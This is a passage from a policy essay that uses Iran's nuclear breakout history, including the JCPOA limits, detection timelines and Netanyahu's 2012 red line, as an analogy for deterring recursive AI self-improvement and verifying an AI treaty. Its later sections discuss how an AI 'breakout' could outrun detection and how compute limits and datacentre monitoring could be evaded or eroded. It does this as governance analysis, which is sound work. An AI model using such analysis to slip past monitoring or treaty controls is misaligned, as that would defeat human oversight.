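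Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* responded to each point. Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the next, so even two years of rapid expansion had added fewer than 14,000. Hurried installation tends to destroy the machines. The planned stockpile cap would cover uranium in every chemical form. A state making its first bomb would want to be certain that it worked, so it would not economise on material.

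The reply also pointed out that inspectors could hardly miss thousands of centrifuges being reinstalled. Kuperman could answer that his scenario was an open dash in which Iran expelled the inspectors. Quick discovery would not lengthen his three-month estimate, but it would give other governments nearly all of that time to respond.

Capacity can also grow during the attempt. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a deliberately crude recalculation from 2026, estimates that if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it could still break out in only six or seven months. That is less time than under the 2015 agreement, because Iran has since learned to install much better machines much faster. The estimate depends on Iran having the machines, or the means to make them, and after two bombing campaigns nobody outside the country knows whether it does. Still, an agreement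 that removes a country's uranium and centrifuges can't remove what its engineers have learned.

Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) adds that even the governments negotiating with Iran reached different breakout estimates from the same data. Their estimates usually assumed that nothing would go wrong, although Iran's programme had run into technical problems for a decade. Most published figures are therefore closer to the shortest plausible time than to the most likely one. That bias is sensible in a warning, but it will mislead a reader who takes the figure as a forecast.

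### What breakout time leaves out

The press has often mistaken breakout time for the time needed to finish a weapon. The Algemeiner's headline made this mistake with the 12-day figure, and VOA reported that Iran could make "a nuclear warhead" in one to two weeks. Crisis Group put the time needed for the weapon at a further 6 to 18 months. An Israeli assessment that leaked in June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the uranium but about two years to build the bomb. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute noted that some analysts thought Iran had already done most of the weapon work, in which case the uranium would be the last thing it needed.

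Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran's breakout time was under a week. US intelligence had concluded that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to a 2026 report by Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site. Anyone who used the breakout estimate to judge how much time was left would have been wrong by months, unless they aimed to act while the uranium was still in known places. One argument for that aim is that a state can hide weapon work more easily than an enrichment plant.

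Several critics doubted that breakout time should be measured to a single bomb. Thielmann (2014), writing for the Arms Control Association, preferred "effective breakout", the time a state would need to build a credible arsenal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that a state with a single bomb's worth could not put it on a missile without a test, and the test would use it up. Brookings added that a state with one crude device is in the most dangerous position, because it has given others a reason to attack and cannot yet retaliate reliably. Kuperman agreed that breaking out to a single bomb was an odd plan, but thought it might still work as a bluff. After three months Iran could announce that it had a weapon, and no government could be sure that it was lying.

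A larger gap in breakout estimates is the covert route, which led the Congressional Research Service to write in 2022 that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's capability. Past cases support this objection. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had worked in secret rather than openly diverting material that inspectors were watching. Acton concluded that American negotiators should accept more centrifuges in return for better means of finding hidden sites.

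However, Corey Hinderstein, a former US official who helped carry out the 2015 agreement, argued that producing the uranium covertly would take longer than a breakout at the declared plants. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* that a larger declared programme makes both routes harder to guard against, all else being equal. If so, limits on centrifuges also help against secret plants, and Acton's trade is less attractive than it looks.

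Breakout estimates leave out intent, and in Iran's case this was their most important omission. Crisis Group noted in March 2015 that Iran's nominal breakout time had been under six months for four years, yet Iran had not dashed for a bomb. The Arms Control Association made a similar point in 2020. Breakout time had fallen by more than half within about a year, but Iran had announced each step to the IAEA in advance and appeared to be seeking sanctions relief. The association also warned that focusing on breakout implies that a state must be stopped before it has one significant quantity, which a government could use to justify a strike.

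Few of these critics wanted to abandon the measure. The Arms Control Association called limits on breakout a critical part of the 2015 agreement, and a critic of the fixation on breakout, writing in War on the Rocks, still said that the United States needed time to react. Brookings valued the measure as "usefully quantitative" because it let negotiators compare one set of limits with another. The Institute for Science and International Security said that the methods were by then well understood and that governments and private groups were reaching similar results. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the timeline had also been helpful for "selling [the agreement] politically", which is a reason to keep using the number but a weak reason to trust it.

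### Subtracting the time to detect

Heinonen treated breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time. If Iran didn't try to hide a breakout, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to take any formal step. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory results on the dust samples would take at least two months, and a second set of samples at least one more. He thought this would leave three or four months to act.

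By his figures, the breakout estimates of 2025 left no warning time, because a breakout would take less than a week and noticing an unconcealed one might take two. American officials, who had sources besides the IAEA, said they could detect an attempt, but nobody could count on inspections alone to give notice. Any remaining time would have come from the work of building a weapon.

Crisis Group had argued ten years earlier that breakout time hardly mattered, because American forces already in the Persian Gulf could strike within days. It saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months. The argument is sound if detection is quick and governments are willing to act at once. Heinonen doubted both, since disputes over what counts as a violation could last for months.

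### The same sum for recursion

A government that wanted to stop a recursion would need the same subtraction:

warning time = (progress still needed ÷ speed-up) − time to detect.

The progress still needed is the gap between the rival's AI and a decisive capability, measured in years of research at the ordinary pace. The speed-up is how many times faster research goes under recursion. The base case here is a tenfold speed-up, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for their scenario of a decade of progress in one year.

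The distance the rival has to cover is harder to estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja cite critics who think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so a year's worth of progress would be a bigger lead than either now holds. At a tenfold speed-up, that progress would take 36.5 days. Five years' worth, half of the decade, would take six months.

If the rival's intelligence service needs one month to establish that a recursion has begun, it has about six days left to decide and act in the one-year case and five months in the five-year case. If it needs three months, the one-year case is over long before the service notices, and the five-year case leaves three months. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, but they show how strongly the time left depends on detection time. Heinonen had a laboratory schedule to consult for detection time, but nobody has one for recursion.

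A constant tenfold pace is also a strong assumption. Each generation of AI might speed up work on the next, or the remaining problems might get harder and computing power might run short. The table compares three paths that begin at ten times the ordinary pace.

| Pace during the recursion | One year's worth of progress | Five years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at tenfold | 37 days | 6 months |
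| Doubles with each year's worth gained | 26 days | 51 days |
| Halves with each year's worth gained, until it is back to the ordinary pace | 53 days | about 3 years |

The path makes a modest difference over the shorter distance, but over the longer one it determines whether the time left is seven weeks or three years. An outsider who had correctly measured the speed-up at the start would still not know which to expect. The uranium calculation doesn't have this problem because, although Iran could add centrifuges during a breakout, the formula fixed the remaining work, which shrank with every kilogram Iran enriched.

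### Measured inputs and assumed ones

Before June 2025, most of the inputs to breakout estimates for Iran came from measurement. Inspectors weighed the declared stock, sampled its enrichment and counted the centrifuges. More than a decade of IAEA reports had established how much the first-generation machines could do, and the Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that the United States was running a set of them to test its own assumptions. The newer machines had a shorter record, so estimates of their output were less precise. The amount of uranium assumed for one bomb was a convention, which Kuperman had reasons to dispute, and estimates of how quickly Iran could rearrange its plants were guesswork. Even so, the official figure for the 2015 agreement and its sharpest critic's differed only by a factor of four.

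For recursion, by contrast, no one has defined the decisive capability that would mark breakout, so no one can measure the distance to it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, explains part of the difficulty in *Refining MAIM*. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Later training and better tools can then improve a finished model considerably, in ways its developers did not foresee. A rival could therefore reach a dangerous level without starting a new training run that others could detect.

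The one relevant measurement of the speed-up is METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic. At that pace, a year's worth of progress takes a little over six months and five years' worth takes about two years and eight months. But METR measured research that people still controlled, so the figure applies only to the approach to the line. The speed beyond the line remains an assumption, because no developer is known to have run a recursion.

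The starting point is also less informative for recursion. A state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60% has only about 3% of the separative work left to do, which is why its last step is so short. No comparable formula converts the share of research a developer has automated into the work remaining, so a developer that has automated 90% of its research might be close to a recursion or stuck for years.

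Iran denied wanting a weapon, and analysts tried to infer its intent from its stock of enriched uranium, whereas OpenAI has announced its target date for an automated researcher. A government that feared recursion would find it easier to establish that a rival's companies wanted to automate research than to establish how far they had got.

### Days to weeks, or months to years

There is little published dispute over how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis believes it could happen in "days to weeks", too fast for rivals to respond. His essay does not give that figure. It reports that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too quickly to be identified and answered, and it quotes a post by Hendrycks saying that one "would likely take months". Abecassis's own objection is that the "breakout" distance between acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software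 by itself, and a decisive advantage is extremely short. He thinks a line drawn at the deployment of automated researchers is as late as a line could be.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt". They do not name the projections in their text. They also do not subtract the time rivals would need to detect the recursion, which makes "plenty" hard to judge.

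The formula gives the pace each side has to assume. To finish one to five years' worth of progress in days to weeks, a recursion would have to run at about a hundred times the ordinary pace, taking 4 days for one year's worth and 18 for five. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that pace only for a single AI researcher, and ten times the ordinary pace for research as a whole. At ten times, five or ten years' worth of progress would take six months or a year, which fits what Hendrycks and Khoja say. But a lead of only one year would take five weeks, and their reassurance fails if detection takes that long.

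So the disagreement is partly about speed and partly about how large a lead would be decisive, and there is little evidence on either. The measured, roughly twofold speed-up gives some support to those who expect months or years, at least for the early stage. It does little to address the worry that the pace would change once people stepped out of the process.

Both sides have proposed what to do if a recursion leaves too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use inspections to agree on earlier lines with wider margins. Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Outsiders can count chips and datacentres, as inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges, but they could not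 yet work out from the count how many months of warning they would have.

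## Lengthening the time left: the 2015 Iran agreement and proposals for an AI equivalent

For the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, governments chose the breakout time they wanted, about a year, and looked for limits on Iran's enrichment that would provide it. Iran concluded the agreement with the E3/EU+3 (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union). Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the others lifted the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear programme.

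### How the limits produced a year

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | Up to 1,044 centrifuges, none enriching uranium | 15 years |
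| Research on newer centrifuges | Small numbers of named types, with no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Reprocessing of spent fuel | None | 15 years |

Iran moved its surplus centrifuges and much of their pipework into storage under IAEA monitoring, and could take a machine out only to replace one that had failed. It also had to sell or dilute nearly all of its low-enriched uranium, which had reached about 10,000 kg.

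The next table separates the effects of these limits. The figures come from the separative-work formula, not official estimates, and are based on each centrifuge doing 1 SWU a year. The cases without a centrifuge limit use the 9,000 machines that Iran had running.

| Case | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium in stock | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 9,000 | Several tonnes at 3.67% | 2½ months |
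| Limit on centrifuges only | 5,060 | Several tonnes at 3.67% | 4½ months |
| Limit on stock only | 9,000 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 6 months |
| Both limits | 5,060 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 10½ months |
| Both limits, but no limit on level | 5,060 | 300 kg at 20% | 2 weeks |

Alone, neither the centrifuge limit nor the stock limit would have provided more than about six months. Together they forced Iran to start any breakout almost from natural uranium, with little more than half its working centrifuges. Both limits depended on the 3.67% enrichment ceiling, because 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20% contains about 40 kg of uranium-235, more than one bomb's worth.

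The result falls short of twelve months because of the output assumed for each centrifuge. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gave actual performance as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year per machine, and at 0.75 the combined limits yield 14 months. JTA's *Moniz Iran deal affords one year buffer to prevent nuclear breakout* (2015) reported that Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, promised "a minimum of a year" for at least ten years, though "about a year" would have been safer.

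Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the centrifuges rather than store them, but Brookings thought that would be worse. Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace centrifuges that wore out, and a legal factory would have made it harder to spot parts on their way to a secret plant.

The JCPOA closed the plutonium route more simply. Iran had been building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that Brookings expected to produce one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. Iran agreed to fill the openings of the reactor's core vessel with concrete and to build a different reactor. The new design would leave about 850 g of plutonium-239 in the fuel after a cycle of about 250 days, compared with a significant quantity of 8 kg. Iran also agreed to send all the spent fuel abroad.

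### Why a year

There is no physical reason for the minimum breakout time to be exactly twelve months. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reported that Kerry told senators in April 2014 that the administration would try for more than a year but might settle for six to twelve months. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until 2013, had also proposed a minimum of six to twelve months. At a briefing in March 2015, according to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a reporter asked why the negotiators had picked a year instead of nine months or fifteen.

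The general reasoning was that a year would give inspectors time to catch a violation and governments time to agree on a response. The JCPOA's procedures allow a rough estimate of how long those steps would take. Heinonen expected confirmation of a concealed violation to take about three months. A complaint could then spend 35 days with a joint commission of the parties, their foreign ministers and an advisory board, followed by 30 days at the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would therefore return after about five months, leaving seven months for them to work or for someone to use force. A nine-month target would have left four months.

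The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* called this a best case. It argued that after eleven years of dealing with Iran's programme, nobody could say whether the IAEA, the United States, the negotiating group or the Security Council would manage the response. But even a slow response could have helped to deter Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says that no agreement could make breakout impossible, so the realistic aim is to make it difficult and unattractive.

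### Inspections and expiry dates

At declared sites, the JCPOA let the IAEA measure enrichment continuously, use electronic seals that transmitted their status, and visit Natanz daily on request. To guard against secret enrichment elsewhere, it also let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. A secret plant would therefore have needed hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges.

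If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to resolve the agency's concerns. After that, the eight members of the joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, so the whole process could take 24 days. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the three European states, the EU and the United States could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

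The Security Council procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", also kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. After a complaint, the Council would vote on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. If the Council did not adopt it within 30 days, the old sanctions would return, so a single permanent member could bring them back by vetoing the resolution.

President Obama acknowledged that some restrictions would lapse after 15 years and that breakout time would then shrink again (Michigan Public, 2015). It could have started shrinking earlier, because from the end of the eighth year Iran could make up to 200 each of two advanced centrifuge types annually, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* called this a "surge capacity" that would be ready when the initial period ended. Heinonen cited estimates that the newer designs would be ten to twenty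 times as efficient as the old ones. At the low end of that range, one year's production of 400 machines would have matched 4,000 old ones, close to the entire capacity that the JCPOA permitted at Natanz.

### How the agreement ended

Iran complied at first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors verified that it had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and destroyed the Arak core. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits.

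Iran waited a year and then abandoned the limits in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level. By January 2020 it had dropped the restrictions on research, resumed enrichment at Fordow and declared that it no longer accepted any limit on the number of its centrifuges. In February 2021, after it had begun enriching to 20%, it ended the additional inspections. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the procedure would have expired. Russia and China refused to recognise their return.

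People who want to reuse the agreement's design argue that outside politics destroyed the agreement. The record up to 2018 supports them, since Iran met the limits and the breakout estimate stayed at about a year. Even after Iran began breaching the limits, the estimate took well over two years to fall to a week. Other governments did not restore the limits in that time, and no breakout target can make governments use the time they have.

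Politics also shaped the agreement's terms. The American promise not to restore sanctions covered the administration, acting consistently with the separate role of Congress, and the next administration restored them. Iran had stated in the text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Each side could therefore undo its concessions, and Iran could do so easily because it had centrifuges in storage. Even if everyone had stayed in, the limit on centrifuge numbers would have ended in January 2026. The limits lengthened breakout time, but only temporarily, and they depended on a political bargain over sanctions.

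### Proposals for AI

The E3/EU+3 and Iran wrote that the JCPOA should set no precedent for any other state, but advocates of a pause in AI development have borrowed its method. In September 2026 one of them proposed that a pause should guarantee a minimum amount of time before a skilled and well-funded team could get from the best permitted AI to a gravely dangerous system, such as one that could improve itself with full autonomy or enable a biological attack. Governments would estimate that time and set the limits to keep it at two or three years. Because the estimate would be poor, a target of that length is meant to give confidence that at least one year remains.

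The proposal relies mainly on limiting how capable a model anyone may keep and how many chips any one organisation may hold. Tightening one limit would allow governments to loosen the other. The proposal's author thought that full self-improvement was only one or two years away, so reaching the target would mean deleting the weights (the trained parameters) of some of the strongest existing models. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authorities would tighten the limits again. The proposal gives no formula, only an illustration in which a weaker model with twice the chips leaves about as much time as a stronger one.

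MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far more detailed. It would limit the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs.

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That is slightly less than developers used for some models near the frontier in 2025.
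- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility.
- States would prohibit research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips.

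The drafters use "breakout" to mean an attempt to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Their treaty would let its governing council limit annual chip production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty, but none of the fifteen articles sets a target breakout time in months.

An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would handle the response. A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, compared with 35 days under the JCPOA's dispute procedure. Sanctions and other pressure would normally come first. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other parties would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still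 be attacked if it resumed.

Inspections of suspected sites would need the consent of both council members, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Iran had no such power under the JCPOA's voting rule. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence service and on whistleblowers, to whom other states would offer asylum. It also depends on the two leading AI powers to police each other. If one of them left, as the United States left the JCPOA, the other would have to enforce the treaty against a nuclear-armed rival.

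### What a limit on computing power would buy

The draft's limits do translate into time for small, hidden clusters. The drafters calculate that 16 H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This resembles the JCPOA calculation, with chips in place of centrifuges and FLOP in place of separative work.

The resemblance weakens as algorithms improve. The separative work in a significant quantity is constant, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls over time. The draft cites a 2024 estimate that it had been falling threefold each year. At that rate, the capability that took the 16 chips two years would take them eight months a year later, and less than three months a year after that. Progress can also jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold saving, and a saving of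 that size would cut two years to about 14 weeks at once.

The drafters want to ban research for this reason. The JCPOA restricted research too: Iran could simulate new centrifuges on computers, but for ten years it needed the joint commission's approval before it built a prototype. That rule was enforceable because a centrifuge has to be built before it can enrich anything, whereas a better training method can be a few pages of mathematics, tested on a small cluster that nobody monitors. The draft provides for resident auditors, interviews with researchers and tracking of where specialists work. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes such monitoring conceivable. They accept that a few people with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

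Large declared datacentres present the opposite problem. The draft would let them keep running existing models under inspection. At the drafters' rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and perform a hundred times as much computation in 12 days. Real training would take longer, but there would still be little time to respond if a government expelled the inspectors. The JCPOA dealt with the same danger by taking two-thirds of Iran's centrifuges out of service. The drafters considered the equivalent, destroying the chips and the factories that make them, and thought rebuilding might then take a decade or more. They kept the chips because of their civilian benefits, and rely on monitoring to make up for the shorter breakout time.

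The effect of a chip limit on the speed of a recursion is harder still to estimate, because it depends on how much AI researchers need computing power for experiments and how far better ideas can replace it. Suppose a treaty halved the chips available to a recursion at the base-case pace, which makes a year's worth of progress in 37 days. If the pace fell in proportion to the number of chips, the time would double to 73 days. If it fell only with the square root of that number, the time would be 52 days. To make that progress take a full year, governments would have to cut the chips to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Both relationships are assumptions, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for fully automated research. Without that measurement, governments could not say how many months an agreed chip limit would give them.

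Enrichment speeds up as uranium nears weapons grade, as Iran's 60% stock showed. The September 2026 proposal overlooks this when it treats uranium as the simple case, arguing that every kilogram takes the same work while AI progress speeds up as it approaches the danger. Uranium differs from AI because the JCPOA's negotiators could calculate the speedup in advance and set the stock limit accordingly.

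A training limit also does not cover the research that AI systems do when they run, which is the activity that defines recursion. The draft concentrates on training because that is easier to verify. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by running. METR's finding that research at Anthropic had since sped up, mostly because of AI, makes that judgement less secure. If it no longer holds, inspectors would have to check what the models in a datacentre were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. The drafters expected such controls to be more invasive, and gave this as a reason to stop before anyone built a system that could automate much of AI research.

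## Declaring the line: Israel's 2012 red line on Iranian uranium and a line on recursion

Iran accepted the JCPOA's limits. Three years earlier, without such an agreement, Israel had announced its own limit and left Iran to decide whether to respect it. A government that wanted to deter recursion before any AI treaty existed would have to do much the same.

### The line at the United Nations

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it with a marker. In *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York* (Netanyahu, 2012), he divided Iran's enrichment into three stages, producing low, medium (20%) and highly enriched uranium. He said Iran had finished the first stage and, at its current pace, would finish the second by the following spring or summer. After that it would need only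 months, perhaps weeks, to make enough material for a bomb. He put the line just before the end of the second stage.

Netanyahu chose enrichment because he thought outsiders could see it and bomb it. Iran could make a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that outsiders might never find in so large a country, but enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in big industrial plants. The line marked the point after which the chance to strike would be lost, as the loading of fuel had at Osirak. He also warned that intelligence agencies are fallible, since for more than two years they had not known that Iran was building an enrichment plant under a mountain. That example counts against his choice, because the plant they missed was the kind of site he called visible.

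The speech gave no weight in kilograms and did not specify what Israel would do if Iran crossed the line, although a reference to sites that "we" could "credibly target" made the threat plain enough. Carnegie Endowment (2013) cited unconfirmed reports that the line was 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, and said that about 200 kg might be enough for a bomb, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. Graham Allison of Harvard used 250 kg. These figures are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas. The Bipartisan Policy Center put the line at 155 kg, apparently counting only the uranium in the gas, which is equivalent to about 230 kg of gas.

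### What Iran did with its 20% uranium

Iran had been enriching uranium to 20% since February 2010. At a plant in Isfahan, it converted some of this uranium from gas into solid uranium oxide to make fuel for the Tehran research reactor. Centrifuges work only on gas, so each kilogram converted was one less that Iran could quickly enrich to 90%.

| IAEA report | 20% uranium produced so far (kg of gas) | Left as gas (kg) |
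|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 232 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| November 2013 | about 410 | 196 |

The August 2012 figures come from the Jerusalem Center's *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013), and those in the next two rows from the Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013). The last stock figure is from IAEA (2013). The last production total is converted from the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure for uranium alone.

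Iran was making nearly 15 kg of enriched uranium a month. The Jerusalem Center calculated that, without conversion, Iran would have had the 225 kg it needed for one bomb by the end of October 2012. Between February and November 2013 it produced about 130 kg but added only 29 kg to its stock of gas, because it converted nearly four-fifths of its output into a form less readily usable for a bomb. Its stock of 196 kg was still two to four months of production short of the various figures given for the red line.

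### Whether the line held

Some Israelis thought the red line had influenced Iran. *The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin 2013) quotes a senior Israeli official who took the first fall in Iran's uranium stock as a sign that Iran had "internalized our red line". Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ynetnews in November 2013 that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

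The order of events complicates this reading. Iran withdrew 96 kg of its 20% uranium between December 2011 and August 2012, before Netanyahu spoke. His timetable already allowed for this, since the remaining 91 kg, growing by 15 kg a month, would reach 225 kg in about nine months, in late May 2013. The speech cannot have caused that first withdrawal, but earlier threats might have. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, told the Daily Telegraph in October 2012 that the conversion had delayed the "moment of truth" by eight to ten months. Otherwise, he said, the crisis would "probably" have peaked before the American election that November, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Israel Says Iran Has Pulled Back From the Brink of Nuclear Weapon* (2012).

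Barak had good reason to credit Israeli pressure, but Israel National News reports that he gave three possible explanations. Iran may have been responding to the public talk of an attack, trying to keep things calm before the American election, or showing the IAEA that it could comply with requests. Iran also had a civilian motive, since the Tehran reactor needed fuel, although the head of its atomic energy organisation had admitted in 2011 that production already exceeded the reactor's needs.

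Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, thought Iran had found a way round the line, because it could turn the oxide back into gas within a week and he doubted that outsiders would notice. Makovsky and Tudin also report his estimate that Iran held as much as 280 kg, excluding the converted material. This looks like a mistake, because Iran had produced 280 kg in total by then and only 167 kg remained as gas. His stronger point was that, with newer centrifuges, Iran could go from 5% uranium to weapons grade in three to five weeks, and Netanyahu's line did not cover uranium at 5%. In February 2013 Iran had almost six tonnes of low-enriched gas, enough for three or four bombs, and had just told the IAEA that it would install faster centrifuges. Iran was respecting the limit on one stock while building up capacity that made the limit less important.

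A third view is that Israel redrew the line to avoid acting. The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line* reports that in 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, judged that Iran had crossed it, and that Netanyahu denied this. Both positions were possible because Netanyahu had not said in his speech whether converted uranium counted. Iran was past the line at 280 kg if it did, but well short if only gas counted. CBS News' *Israeli official* described the line itself as moving back several months, but Barak was talking about when Iran would reach it.

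On this evidence, Iran could calculate the threshold and deliberately stayed below it for 14 months after the speech, until diplomacy replaced the threat. Fear of attack was probably one cause, but the record is not enough to separate its effect from those of the reactor's needs and the approach of serious talks.

Under the interim deal of November 2013, Iran agreed to dilute or convert all its gas enriched to 20%. IAEA (2014) reported that enrichment above 5% had stopped and that the last 161 kg was being diluted or converted. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", and Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, replied that by his own measure he should have welcomed it. Allison was right about the measure, but the deal left Iran with its centrifuges, and the Jerusalem Center had warned months earlier against a settlement that halted one part of the programme and let the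 others continue. A red line that covers only part of a government's worry can leave that government unsatisfied even when the other side respects it.

### No weapon, or no capability

The United States had a different line. President Obama told Israeli television in 2013 that it was Iran being on the verge of acquiring a bomb, which would take "over a year or so", and that he didn't want to "cut it too close" (The Forward, *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*). Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran from having the capability to make a bomb. So did Mitt Romney, Obama's opponent in 2012, whose campaign would not say what it meant by "capability".

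Hymans and Gratias, comparing the two positions, argue that the Israeli one treats a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. If that is wrong, and the weapon itself is hard to build, a government can wait longer. Netanyahu identified a weakness in the American position, which depends on detecting the work that comes after enrichment, even though that work can be done in small places.

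The allies also differed in military power. Once Iran's enrichment was inside Barak's "zone of immunity" at Fordow, Israel would have to trust others with its survival. The Jewish Press described this dependence as a breach of the self-reliance on which the state was founded. The United States had heavier bombs and so did not face the same deadline.

Iran was moving towards immunity from attack throughout, and that immunity did not depend on the size of the uranium stock, which Netanyahu had used to draw his line. After Iran began installing centrifuges at Fordow, Israeli officials urged Washington to consider destroying the plant if it started enriching to 20%. The plant did so in December 2011, and nobody attacked. By August 2012 it held 2,140 centrifuges, of which 646 were running. The United States meanwhile asked Israel to be patient. Iran could stay short of both Israel's early line,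 which Israel had limited means to enforce at Fordow, and the late American line, which the United States had ample means to enforce.

The political scientist James Lebovic objected that both sides in this argument were measuring the wrong thing. In *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016), he argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on tangible indicators, as Cold War debates had on missile counts, and too little on what Iran wanted. But intentions are hard to put in a threat. A government can specify how much uranium is too much, but if it draws the line at a decision to build a bomb, people will argue about whether that decision has been made.

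### From 60% to no enrichment

Nobody renewed the 2012 line when Iran began to leave the JCPOA. After Iran exceeded the limit on its low-enriched stock in 2019, Netanyahu pledged that Israel would not allow Iran to develop nuclear weapons, according to Crisis Group, but the pledge included no numerical threshold.

Iran started enriching to 60% in April 2021, and neither Israel nor the United States answered with a military strike. President Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch. His envoy, Robert Malley, said that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, pointed out that earlier presidents could make threats without deciding what would trigger them, because Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. They wrote that with breakout down to about a month,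 the administration needed to decide which advances it would fight to prevent.

By November 2023 Iran had 128.3 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for three bombs if enriched further, according to IAEA figures reported by the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2023). That was far past the line Netanyahu had drawn, which was one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20%. In August 2024 Gabriel Noronha, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, was still urging American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a red line in *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024).

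The explicit line that the United States eventually drew was much stricter. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, suggested in April 2025 that Iran might keep enriching to 3.67%, said a day later that it must stop altogether, and in May called enrichment itself the red line. Iran refused to stop. It had been enriching for most of two decades, defying Security Council resolutions that had called on it to halt since 2006. Deterrence usually means threatening a government to keep it from doing something, but the United States was demanding that Iran give up what it already had. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to found deterrence theory, called such demands "compellence" and thought them harder to enforce. A government that complies has to retreat in public, and it may expect another demand to follow.

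### The promise inside the threat

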